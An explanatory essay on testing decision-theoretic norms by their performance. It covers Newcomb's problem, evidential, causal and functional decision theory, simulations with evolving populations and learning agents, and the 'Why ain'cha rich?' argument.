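# Testing philosophical norms by how well they perform

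## What does it mean to test a norm by its results?

In philosophy, a norm is a rule for how one ought to choose, act or believe, rather than a description of how people actually do. "Keep your promises" is a norm, and so is "believe a claim only as strongly as the evidence supports it". Most philosophical arguments about norms rely on intuitions about particular cases or on axioms from which a norm follows. Some philosophers also use evidence of how well a norm's followers do. They first state the norm as a formalism, which is a version exact enough for a computer to follow or a mathematician to prove theorems about. Such tests exist for rules of individual choice, strategies of cooperation, and rules about how strongly to believe things.

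The practice is still uncommon. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman (2021), in *The computational philosophy*, trace computer simulation in philosophy back to work by Brian Skyrms and Patrick Grim in the 1990s, yet they found only one article on it in five recent handbooks of philosophical method. They reply to the complaint that simulation is "just not philosophy" by pointing out that a method's rarity doesn't settle whether philosophers ought to use it. Any test of a norm must likewise get from facts to a conclusion about what people ought to do.

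### Norms and the people who break them

A survey of what people do cannot count directly against a norm, however many people it covers, because people can violate a norm without showing that it is wrong. A law of physics would be false if planets did not move as it predicts, but a driver who runs a red light does not refute the traffic code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* similarly notes that a person may mistakenly value a bet at more or less than the odds warrant, and that this does not refute the rule for valuing bets.

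Many norms can be tested by their results because they are meant to serve an aim. Immanuel Kant distinguished categorical imperatives, which bind a person whatever her aims, from hypothetical imperatives, which direct her to the means to an end she already has. *Means-ends rationality and categorical imperatives in empirical inquiry* applies this distinction to rules of belief. One can defend such a rule by its intuitive plausibility and internal consistency, or by how well it attains the objectives that motivate inquiry. The second defence includes a factual claim that could turn out to be wrong, namely that following the rule leads to those objectives.

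Larry Laudan, a philosopher of science, held that every rule of scientific method, when fully stated, is a hypothetical imperative. Karl Popper's advice to avoid ad hoc hypotheses, for example, becomes "if one wants very risky theories, one ought to avoid ad hoc hypotheses." *The Empirical Character of Methodological Rules* (Schmaus, 2022) adds that even if such rules are in principle true by analysis of their terms, their warrant is in practice empirical. Gerald Doppelt objected that the basic standards of method are not hypothetical imperatives, and *Are Methodological Rules Hypothetical Imperatives?* (Resnik, 2022) finds neither account satisfactory. Testing norms by their results requires only that some norms serve an aim and that their defenders accept that aim as their own, which is a much weaker condition than Laudan's claim.

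Norms of choice are good candidates for testing by results. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, compares the decision theorist to a pharmacologist, who finds out what a drug does and leaves others to define disease and cure. On this view, decision theory is about means and takes ultimate aims as given, so the test does not cover disputes over which outcomes are good.

### The four parts of a test

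Testing a norm by its results requires four things. The first is a rule, stated exactly enough that anyone who runs it on the same input gets the same answer, or the same odds if the rule randomises. The second is a set of environments, which are the real or simulated situations where the rule's actions lead to outcomes. The third is a score, such as money, offspring or forecast error. The fourth is a way to combine scores across environments, because few rules do best in all of them.

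Which rule counts as better can depend on how the scores are turned into a ranking. Suppose rule R earns 10 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while rule S earns 4 in both. If the first environment makes up a share p of all cases, R averages 10p and S averages 4, so R has the higher average only if p is above 40%. S has the better worst case, 4 against 0. Regret, the shortfall from the better rule in each environment, is at most 4 for R and 6 for S, so comparing maximum regret favours R whatever p is. The scores are not in dispute, so running the rules more times would not settle which is better. Researchers do choose different criteria. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) ranks programs that learn from reward by their worst case, the criterion that favours S here.

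Greene wants the agents in a test to have beliefs that match the real chances, since otherwise the test measures how misinformed they are. Similarly, we don't fault a flu treatment for failing to help patients who wrongly think they have flu. He also excludes environments that reward or punish agents for the theory they hold rather than for what they choose. If a demon kills everyone who follows a certain theory, their deaths are not evidence about the theory itself.

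### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

A person who must pick between R and S may not know which environment she is in. She can still have a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that it is the first one, and put that credence in the place of p. At a credence of 0.5, R has an expected score of 5 and S of 4. If the scores measure how much she values each outcome, they are utilities, and the weighted average is the expected utility. In general, for an act a and the possible states of the world s,

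EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) × U(a and s),

where the sum runs over all the states. Standard decision theory tells a person to choose an act for which this number is highest.

One difficulty is how to interpret "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He has forgotten that studying raises the probability of passing. One could repair his reasoning by reading "P(s if a)" as the conditional probability of s given a, which counts a as evidence about s. But one event can be evidence for another without helping to cause it. When a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss does not influence the second.

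The gap matters in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted her choice, putting the million in the opaque box if the prediction was one-boxing and leaving the box empty if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all this.

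| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Three theories give three readings of "if". (Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, and that dollars measure utility.)

A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act a with the highest E(U | a), the expected utility given that one does a. One-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, so its expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected utility of two-boxing is only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so a follower of EDT takes one box.

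Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act a with the highest E(U | do(a)). The expression do(a), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means setting the act to a, working out everything the act causes, and leaving all else as it was. The prediction has already been made, so the agent's credence q that the box is full is the same for both acts. One-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000q and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes whatever q is. Several other formulations of CDT give the same answer here.

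Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the act a with the highest E(U | do(F = a)), where F is the output of the agent's own decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose this rule in *Functional Decision Theory*, arguing that a good predictor effectively has a working model of that procedure. The prediction therefore nearly always matches the act, much as two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe must agree on a sum, and setting F sets both. The expected utilities are the same as under EDT, so an agent who follows FDT takes one box.

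*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) treats decision theories as algorithms that take a formal description of a problem and return an act. EDT and CDT are nearly exact enough to run this way, though EDT needs a convention for acts to which the agent assigns probability zero, because conditioning on them is undefined. FDT has a larger gap. It needs a map of which things in the world depend on the output of which procedure, and Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for drawing one. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory. In a test, the programmer therefore has to draw the map by hand, so FDT's score depends partly on the programmer's choices.

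The prisoner's dilemma is similar to Newcomb's problem, but with a second person in the predictor's place. Two players who cannot communicate each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same sums as in Newcomb's problem. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. If the players meet once and their reasoning has nothing in common, followers of all three theories defect. If the other player is a psychological twin who reasons exactly the same way, followers of EDT and FDT cooperate, while followers of CDT still defect because neither player's act causes the other's.

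R and S have actual counterparts among these theories. In the smoking lesion problem, an imaginary lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares value the pleasure of smoking at $1,000 and escape from cancer at $1,000,000. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke. Followers of EDT in its standard form refrain because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, and they lose $1,000 without being any healthier. EDT leads CDT by $979,000 in Newcomb's problem and trails by $1,000 in the lesion problem. If payoffs are averaged over a mix of the two, EDT scores higher than CDT whenever more than one problem in 980 is a Newcomb problem. That result depends more on the sums in Nozick's story than on the merits of either theory, and a tester who counted problems won would get a different ranking.

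### Simulation, theorem and trial

It is easy to write one's own answer to a decision problem into the test environment without noticing. Newcomb's problem, for example, can be written as a short program. In *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024), the boxes hold $1 and $10, and the program draws a prediction and a choice at random, then discards every case in which the two differ. In the remaining cases, taking both boxes brings $1 and taking one brings $10. Discarding the mismatches treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, which is EDT's reading of "if". A causal decision theorist would set the choice directly and leave the prediction unchanged, and her program would favour two-boxing.

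That program has only four cases, so it can go through them all. A simulation in the usual sense runs the rules in a sample of the very many possible environments and records the scores. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, for instance, has FDT compete directly with other theories in an evolving population. The result holds for the settings that someone ran and may hold for similar ones. A theorem about performance covers every case in a defined class, including those nobody thought to try. Simulation can also find a result that someone later proves. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman mention a result about how signals acquire meaning, which Skyrms first found by simulation in 1996 and Simon Huttegger proved more generally in 2007.

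A theorem holds only under its assumptions, though. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers claim one decision theory outperforms another without defining performance. He defines a theory's performance as the average utility in a population if a policy-maker could make everyone follow that theory. He assumes that people's beliefs are correct where their theory needs them, and that a person's decision theory affects her utility only through her acts. Under these assumptions, CDT does at least as well as EDT. His own theory, on which each person maximises the utility she expects for herself rather than the population average, does at least as well as any other theory. This second result is less impressive than it sounds, because the assumption of correct beliefs means that followers of his theory know exactly what each act would bring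 them.

Newcomb's problem falls outside the class if the predictor can detect a person's decision theory, because the theory then affects the payout through the prediction as well as through the act. Sjölander works this case out separately. Let Δ be the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing. If followers of EDT one-box, CDT does better when Δ is smaller than the small sum divided by the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold is 0.001, so EDT does better if the switch changes even two predictions in a thousand. The usual version of the problem does not specify Δ. If the predictor goes only by age, sex and education, changing someone's decision theory does not affect the prediction, so Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000.

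In a trial, actual people or machines follow the rules and are scored on what happens. Simulations and theorems don't provide such real outcomes, but sometimes a trial is impossible. Mayo-Wilson and Zollman describe how the US Centers for Disease Control asked in 2013 what would have happened in Tajikistan's 2010 polio outbreak if a wider age range of children had been vaccinated. Nobody could rerun the outbreak, so researchers built models of it, and one model showed almost no benefit. How much to trust that result depends on how closely the model resembles Tajikistan. According to Greene, decision theorists have another reason to do without trials, because they want theories that succeed across possible worlds and a trial samples only this one.

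Still, an easy test can count against a norm. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. Under the usual axioms of game theory, neither side is better, so players should pick at random, which would win half the time. A large majority of people name heads. If 80% do, two strangers match in 68% of cases. This counts against the random rule because people who ignore it win more often. Their ignoring it would prove nothing by itself, any more than the driver at the red light does.

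## What happens when decision theories are run in simulated Newcomb problems?

To test a decision theory in a simulated Newcomb problem, a programmer has to write one program that chooses and another that predicts the choice. The theory rarely specifies every detail of either. Researchers have run such simulations with an evolving population, with programs that learn from reward, and with an agent that plans for the worst case. One-boxers did well in some of these tests, but in others the program drifted into two-boxing and earned less than it could have. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers wrote the two programs.

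### An evolving population

Topper simulated FDT and CDT agents playing a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. The population of 10,000 began with equal numbers of FDT agents, unconditional cooperators, and defectors, who represented CDT because its followers always defect in a single game. In each generation, the program paired agents at random 100 times. It then copied 1% of them, choosing high earners more often, and removed 1%, choosing low earners more often. It also reassigned 0.1% to a random type to simulate mutation.

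Before each game, each agent receives a signal about the other's type. The signal is right 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. Only FDT agents use it. Topper assumes that two FDT agents who receive the same signal always make the same choice, so an FDT agent who thinks she has met another one can reason that if she cooperates, the other probably will too. With these payoffs, FDT agents cooperate when the signal is "FDT" and defect otherwise.

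| | Against a defector | Against a cooperator | Against an FDT agent | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDT agent | 3.85 | 9.85 | 6.70 | 6.8 |
| Defector (CDT) | 4.00 | 10.00 | 4.30 | 6.1 |
| Cooperator | 1.00 | 7.00 | 1.30 | 3.1 |

FDT agents do slightly worse than defectors against the two simple types, because a wrong signal sometimes leads them to cooperate, but they more than make up for this loss when they meet each other.

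FDT's advantage disappears if the signal is unreliable. Under FDT, cooperating gains an agent 3 if the other player is an FDT agent who has also read the signal correctly, and loses 3 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if the first case is more likely than not. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, Topper's FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than CDT agents. They began to take over when it was right about 65% of the time.

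FDT also took over from a small minority, but only with mutation switched on. Without it, CDT kept its lead of about nine to one. Topper reports that the FDT agents started cooperating with each other only when the two groups were about equal in size. Topper concludes that CDT is "vulnerable to invasion", which is true in this environment, but the FDT agents reached half the population through random reassignment rather than better performance, since until then they defected like everyone else and earned the same.

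Topper left EDT out "due to EDT's problems and unpopularity". That is a pity, because followers of EDT also cooperate with their twins, so EDT might well have matched FDT. The runs show that programs that cooperate with their likely copies can displace programs that always defect, but not which theory should get the credit.

Topper's next game would have separated FDT from EDT. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes, and the predictor fills the large one only if it predicts that she would take only that box on seeing both full. Once an agent sees the large prize, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the prize is missing, so EDT, like CDT, takes both. FDT still takes only the large box if the predictor is accurate enough. With a large prize H, a small prize L and accuracy p, a one-boxer expects pH + (1 − p)L and a two-boxer expects (1 − p)H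 + L. For prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and an accuracy of 99%, a one-boxer expects 9,910 and a two-boxer 1,100, and FDT spread quickly.

Topper then drew the prizes at random, along with an accuracy between 50% and 100%. FDT took over in three of the six runs, and the lowest accuracy of those three was 68.9%. This is close to what the formulas predict. If the prizes are equally likely to fall anywhere in their range, one-boxing pays more in about 61% of the possible settings. In the rest, FDT agents also take both boxes, so the theories tie. The simulation therefore adds little to what one can work out on paper, and six runs would be too few to correct the formulas if they were wrong.

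A third game shows how much the results depend on how a programmer implements a theory. Each player names a number from 0 to 100 and earns more the closer it is to two thirds of the average. At first, a third of the players guess at random, a third follow CDT and a third follow FDT. Topper's CDT agents leave other CDT agents out when they forecast the average, on the grounds that CDT treats those agents' guesses as independent of one's own. They guess 23.68 in the first round. The FDT agents count everyone and guess 21.05, which is exactly right. FDT eventually settles at about 78% of the population and CDT at 22%.

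But CDT requires an agent only to treat her guess as having no influence on the other guesses, not to ignore a third of the players. If the CDT agents had correct beliefs about one another, both groups would guess 20 in the first round, which would again be exactly right, and neither group would do better than the other. Topper concedes that the behaviour of these CDT agents is "perhaps rather shallow".

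### Programs that learn which acts pay

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, studied programs that learn from reward instead of calculating what to do from a theory, as Topper's agents did. Such a program estimates how much reward each act earns in each situation, and corrects the estimate whenever it tries the act. It mostly chooses the act with the highest estimate and experiments less over time. At any moment it has a policy, a rule giving the probability of each act in each situation.

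In the environments researchers normally use, the reward depends on the situation and the act. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, it can also depend directly on the policy. They give the example of a self-driving car that chooses at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. It may well have fewer accidents on careful days and lose little time. If the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, other drivers will learn this and cut in front of them, so the cars will be slower than the first car was on its careful days.

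Their version of Newcomb's problem works the same way. The program takes one box with probability p, and the opaque box contains 10 with that same probability p and is otherwise empty. The transparent box contains 5. One-boxing therefore earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Averaged over the program's own choices, the reward is

p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

The average payoff rises from 5 for a program that always takes two boxes to 10 for one that always takes one. Yet at any fixed p, two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. The program compares acts under its current policy, so it shifts towards two-boxing. That lowers p, which reduces the estimated payoffs of both acts but leaves the gap between them at 5. If the program settles on a policy, it will always take two boxes and earn 5 instead of the 10 it could have earned by always taking one.

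Bell and colleagues prove a general result behind this. A policy is ratifiable if, given that one follows it, none of the alternatives is better than the acts it selects. Suppose that a program's estimates become accurate for whatever policy it approaches, and that it ends up almost always taking the act it rates highest. Then it can converge only to a ratifiable policy. At any other policy, accurate estimates would show that some act does better than one the program is taking, and the program would move away. In their Newcomb problem, always taking two boxes is the only ratifiable policy. (There is an odd exception for programs that stop experimenting early. One of these can go on taking one box forever and earn 10, because it never gets an accurate estimate of what two boxes would bring.)

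Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision must be ratifiable. The theorem shows which policy a common kind of learning program ends up with, but it doesn't settle that disagreement. In this case, the ratifiable policy earns the least of all available policies.

A ratifiable policy can also be the best one. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has already decided which of two cities to visit tomorrow, based on a prediction of where you will be. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Bell and colleagues give 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and have Death choose each city with the same probability as the program does. Always going to the same city is fatal, while choosing with a fair coin earns 5 on average. The coin is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. But a program that nearly always picks whichever option it currently rates highest can't imitate a fair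 coin, so its policy never settles.

Other programs can mix their acts, with probabilities that rise smoothly with the estimates. Bell and colleagues tested these on a variant where dying in Aleppo still earns 5 and the best policy is to flee two thirds of the time. The programs reliably learned this policy as long as they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But in another problem, which has three acts, the only ratifiable policy is an even mix, and a program close to that mix tends to drift away from it. Bell and colleagues prove that the program never converges, so a tester has no final policy to score. They suspect that programs also fail to converge in rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies their probabilities, if a win counts as 1 and a loss as −10. In five runs of this game, a program that nearly always played the move it estimated to be best kept switching between moves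 in longer and longer cycles.

### An agent that compares whole policies

The learning programs go wrong in Newcomb's problem because they attach values to acts. Bell and colleagues mention earlier work on programs that attach values to policies instead, which end up with the best policy among those they consider. An infra-Bayesian agent also compares policies, but by calculation. It uses ordinary probabilities for some of its uncertainty. For the rest, it keeps a set of possibilities without assigning them probabilities, and judges each policy by its worst case among them.

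*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* tests an agent on a Newcomb problem with $1 in the transparent box and a possible $10 in the opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability a, one-boxing earns an average of 10a dollars. Two-boxing earns $11 when the predictor is wrong and $1 when it is right, for an average of 11 − 10a dollars. One-boxing is therefore better when a is above 0.55. The agent took one box above this threshold and two boxes below it.

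This result is less impressive than it may sound, because the programmers gave the agent the complete table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had no rival possibilities to be cautious about, so the distinctive part of the theory had no effect. The agent calculated what each policy would earn and picked the highest, and any program that did the same calculation would have earned the same amount.

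An agent following EDT would also have earned the same amount. The paper acknowledges this, but says that EDT misrepresents the causal structure of the problem and that the infra-Bayesian agent takes the optimal act "for the correct reason". That may be true, but equal payoffs can't be evidence for it. Testing the claim would require a problem in which the two agents act differently. The smoking lesion is an obvious candidate, since standard EDT does worse there because of how it treats evidence, but the paper doesn't report such a comparison.

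The paper's other experiments use slot machines with two levers rather than Newcomb problems. In one, the first lever pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent pulls the second lever because 0.4 is a better worst case than 0.3. The paper compares it with Bayesian agents, which need definite starting probabilities. The experimenters made these agents certain of some extreme combination, such as 0.7 for the first lever and 0.4 for the second, which would lead an agent to pull the first lever. The paper acknowledges that a Bayesian who spread her belief evenly over the whole range would also pull the second lever, so the infra-Bayesian agent's advantage depends on the starting beliefs of the Bayesian it is compared with.

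The "trap bandit" gives a better idea of how much an agent loses by being cautious. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a safe world neither lever can lose anything, but in a risky world the better lever also carries a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to being in a risky world. The table gives each agent's median regret relative to the best policy for someone who knew which world she was in. The Bayesian agents here always pull the lever they currently rate higher.

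| | 99% of worlds risky | 99% of worlds safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Infra-Bayesian agent | 9.6 | 39.6 |
| Bayesian agent who starts with the right odds | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Bayesian agent who thinks 1% of worlds are risky | 609.6 | 0.4 |

In the last column, the two Bayesian agents are the same agent because 1% is the correct figure there. The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian that is badly wrong about the danger, but no better than one that is right. Where danger is rare, it keeps avoiding a lever that is almost always harmless. How one ranks the agents depends on how often one expects the Bayesian's starting odds to be that wrong, which the experiment doesn't measure.

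### What the predictor responds to

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the program's probability of one-boxing, whereas in most versions it foresees the act itself. Bell and colleagues point out that the usual kind of predictor would make the problem an ordinary one for their programs. If the predictor always foresees the act, one-boxing brings 10 and two-boxing brings 5, so the same program that used to drift into two-boxing will learn to take one box and earn twice as much.

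They argue that a predictor that knows only the probability of each act is more realistic for AI, since someone who has an AI's source code may be able to tell how likely each act is without being able to tell which one will occur. Such a predictor can be inaccurate. If a program takes one box half the time, the prediction will match its act only half the time. Nozick avoided this problem by stipulating that the opaque box is empty if the chooser randomises. Under his rule, a learning program that was still experimenting would always find the opaque box empty, because experimenting is a form of randomising.

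It also matters whether later predictions depend on earlier choices. Suppose the prizes are again 10 and 5, and the predictor assumes that people will repeat their last choice. Taking one box now gives up 5 and puts 10 in the box next time. CDT itself then recommends taking one box until the final round to anyone who cares about the next round more than half as much as this one, so it would be no objection to CDT if one-boxers got rich in such a game. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) rules this out by requiring that nobody has any stake in future predictions, which probably means that each person can play only once. The simulated agents play many rounds, but only so that selection or learning can take place. Their predictors don't look at past choices. Topper's predictor gets a signal of what the agent will do, and Bell and colleagues' predictor reads the current policy.

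Neal mainly asks how anyone could build a real predictor. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, EDT recommends one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%, so a fairly crude predictor would do, such as one that uses statistics about groups of people. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to group A, in which only 5% take one box, and 20% belong to group B, in which 55% do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everybody in B and for a random 13.9% of people in A. It correctly predicts the choices of 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers. These figures can be used to work out roughly what people win on average.

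| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Group B | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | $770,000 | $231,000 |

One-boxers are much richer overall, which leads people to ask two-boxers "Why ain'cha rich?" But within each group, two-boxers are $1,000 ahead. One-boxers do better overall because most of them belong to group B, and nobody gets into group B by taking one box. Neal concludes that one should take both boxes against a predictor like this, as CDT recommends. A simulation would favor one-boxing if it recorded only the bottom row, but two-boxing if it compared people within the same group.

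The theories stop disagreeing here if a person knows her group and how the predictor treats it. She then can't learn anything more about the box from her own choice, so EDT would also tell her to take both. Neal suggests using groups that people can't place themselves in, such as ones based on brain volume or gene variants. The experimenter would also have to find out how often each group takes one box. Neal thinks this would require running fake games first, with false evidence that the predictions were reliable, because what people say about a hypothetical game is a poor guide to what they would do in a real one.

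Psychologists have tried something similar on a small scale. Neal describes a 1992 experiment in which Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 participants that a computer program had already predicted their choice from their earlier answers, and that 92% of one-boxers had found the prize so far, compared with 17% of two-boxers. The program did not exist. Sixty-five percent of the participants took one box, though only about a dollar was at stake. Shafir and Tversky later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the earlier answers. They picked the rule using the same 40 people, so it would probably do worse on others, but it suggests that modest accuracy is achievable.

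Neal argues that a predictor with near-perfect accuracy would have to simulate each person's thoughts in detail, which nobody can do at present. Functionalism holds that a mind depends on the right processes, not on what carries them out. If that is true, the simulated person would be conscious and couldn't tell that she was simulated. Neal argues that CDT then recommends taking one box.

If a participant in Newcomb's problem is the simulated person, her choice does cause the prediction. Suppose she wants the real participant to end up with as much money as possible. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one gains $1,000,000 if she is simulated and loses $1,000 if she isn't. Taking one box is therefore better on average if her credence that she is simulated is more than 1 in 1,001, and at even odds it is better by $499,500.

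This argument fails if functionalism is false, or if the simulated person doesn't care what the real one wins. But it shows that the claim "a follower of CDT takes both boxes" depends partly on an assumption about the predictor. Topper programmed CDT to take both boxes in a test with a 99% accurate predictor, which assumes that the agent is practically certain it isn't the simulation inside the predictor.

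## Does ending up richer show that a decision theory is correct?

In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxers win an average of $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. In the best-known argument for EDT, "Why ain'cha rich?", its followers ask followers of CDT why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Both sides accept the averages but disagree about whether they are evidence about which choice is rational.

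### The argument step by step

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, restates in four steps a version of the argument by Ahmed and Price (2010), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*:

1. In Newcomb problems, people who take one box win more on average than people who take both.
2. Everyone can see that this is true.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better than two-boxing.
4. So CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

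The argument's conclusion is that taking one box is rational. The first step follows from the description of the predictor, so it needs no experiment. The second step rules out luck. A lottery winner is richer than her neighbours, but nobody could have foreseen that, so her wealth doesn't show that buying the ticket was sensible.

The argument's first problem is the word "better" in the third step. One-boxers win more on average, but each would have won $1,000 more by taking both boxes. A follower of CDT can accept the third step as a claim about averages but deny that the averages matter.

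One could close the gap by adding the premise that a rational choice is one with the highest expected return, meaning the average return given that one makes the choice. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), points out that this premise is just EDT. He thinks the argument is stronger as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the best explanation is supposed to be that they choose rationally, so two-boxers have to offer a better one.

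### Who had the chance of a million?

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard explanation of why one-boxers end up richer in 1978, and David Lewis, himself a two-boxer, endorsed it in 1981. On this account, the predictor had "richly pre-rewarded" the irrational choice. A one-boxer who finds a million could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer who finds only the $1,000 could not have left with more. The two groups had different opportunities, and the two-boxers took all the money available to them.

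Greene warns against a loose version of this reply, in which the predictor rewards people for being irrational. The predictor actually rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons.

Wells illustrates the reply with a game called Bluecomb, much like Neal's example of groups A and B. An observer fills the opaque box for people who appear to have blue eyes, and blue-eyed people tend to take one box. They end up richer, but only because of their eyes. Wells says the same explanation applies in Newcomb's problem if the predictor uses a brain scan to fill the box for people with some neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack.

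But the players in Bluecomb know their own eye colour, so EDT also tells them to take both boxes. In Newcomb's problem a person doesn't know what the scan found, and a follower of EDT can say that this is what makes the average for people who choose as she does relevant to her.

Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues against the claim that two-boxers had no chance of a million. He begins with a kind of example that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt devised for debates about free will. A man called Black has put a chip in Jones's brain to detect a pattern that must occur there before Jones can decide to vote for John McCain. If the chip detects the pattern, Black will make Jones vote for Barack Obama. The pattern never occurs, and Jones votes for Obama of his own accord. Philosophers who use such examples typically say that Jones had no opportunity to vote for McCain.

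Ahmed then replaces the votes with money. Button O pays Jones $1,000 and button M ordinarily pays nothing. If the chip detects the pattern that must precede a decision to press M, Black adds $1,000,000 to the payout, whichever button Jones presses. This is a Newcomb problem in which pressing M is one-boxing. Jones presses O and gets $1,000. If he had no opportunity to vote for McCain, then by the same reasoning he had no opportunity to press M without getting the million. But he had an opportunity to press M, so he had an opportunity to get the million.

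A two-boxer can answer that Jones could have voted for McCain. Black was not interfering, so if Jones had pressed the other button, the machine would have counted his vote. Ahmed accepts that this answer is consistent. He claims only that nobody can hold both Lewis's reply and the usual view of Frankfurt's examples. He also mentions a case from the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the opaque box may hold a wish that would save a million terminally ill children and the transparent box holds a stick of gum. Ahmed thinks it reasonable to blame someone who takes both boxes. Many people will agree, but perhaps only because the gum is worth so little that the slightest doubt about CDT is enough reason to leave the gum behind.

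### Cases in which EDT earns less

If winning more on average shows that a theory is right, EDT should never do worse than a rival theory. In 2008 the philosopher Frank Arntzenius described a case in which it seems to. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win it. If you hear that you will win, betting on the Red Sox is evidence that you will win $2 instead of $1. If you hear that you will lose, it is evidence that you will lose $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, which loses an average of 70 cents a game. According to Arntzenius, CDT recommends the Yankees every time, which gains an average of 70 cents.

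Ahmed and Price object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages over the wrong set of acts. Wells explains the second point by saying that someone who has heard that she will win should compare herself with others who have heard the same. Among them, everyone who bets on the Red Sox wins $2 and everyone who bets on the Yankees wins $1. Wells also finds that CDT's advice is less stable than Arntzenius assumed. Suppose a follower of CDT hears that she will lose and expects to bet on the Yankees. She must then expect the Yankees to lose, so under CDT she should bet on the Red Sox. Once she expects to bet on the Red Sox, under CDT she should bet on the Yankees.

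Wells wanted a case without these faults. One candidate lets people look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. A follower of EDT who looks will take both boxes whatever she sees, so the opaque box is probably empty. If the predictor is 90% accurate, she will pay up to $799,000 not to look. Paying that much seems absurd, but she still ends up richer than followers of CDT when the fee is small, so the case can't be used to make the original argument against EDT instead of CDT.

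In the case Wells settled on, a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free, which gains $1,000 on average, or pay $3,000 for it, which loses $2,000 on average. A predictor then forecasts whether you will pay for the box. It turns a light on if the box holds the check and the forecast is that you will take it for free. It turns the light off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that you will pay. Otherwise, it tosses a coin to set the light. Before you choose, you can look at the light for free or spend $2,000 to choose without looking.

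If the predictor is always right, the average winnings from the box are as follows.

| | People who pay for the box | People who take it for free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Everyone | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

Once a follower of EDT sees the light, she pays for the box whatever the light's colour, because payers do better in both of the first two rows. She can foresee this, but before she looks, the bottom row applies, and she would rather take the box for free. So she spends $2,000 to avoid seeing the light and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT takes the box for free whether or not she looks, and gains $1,000 on average. Since a fair coin filled the box before the predictor did anything, Wells concludes that both had the same opportunities and attributes the loss to EDT.

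One objection is that the follower of EDT does worse only because she has no way to commit herself. If she could write down both choices in advance and have someone else carry them out, EDT would tell her to skip the fee and take the free box. Wells replies that followers of CDT do better even though they can't commit themselves either.

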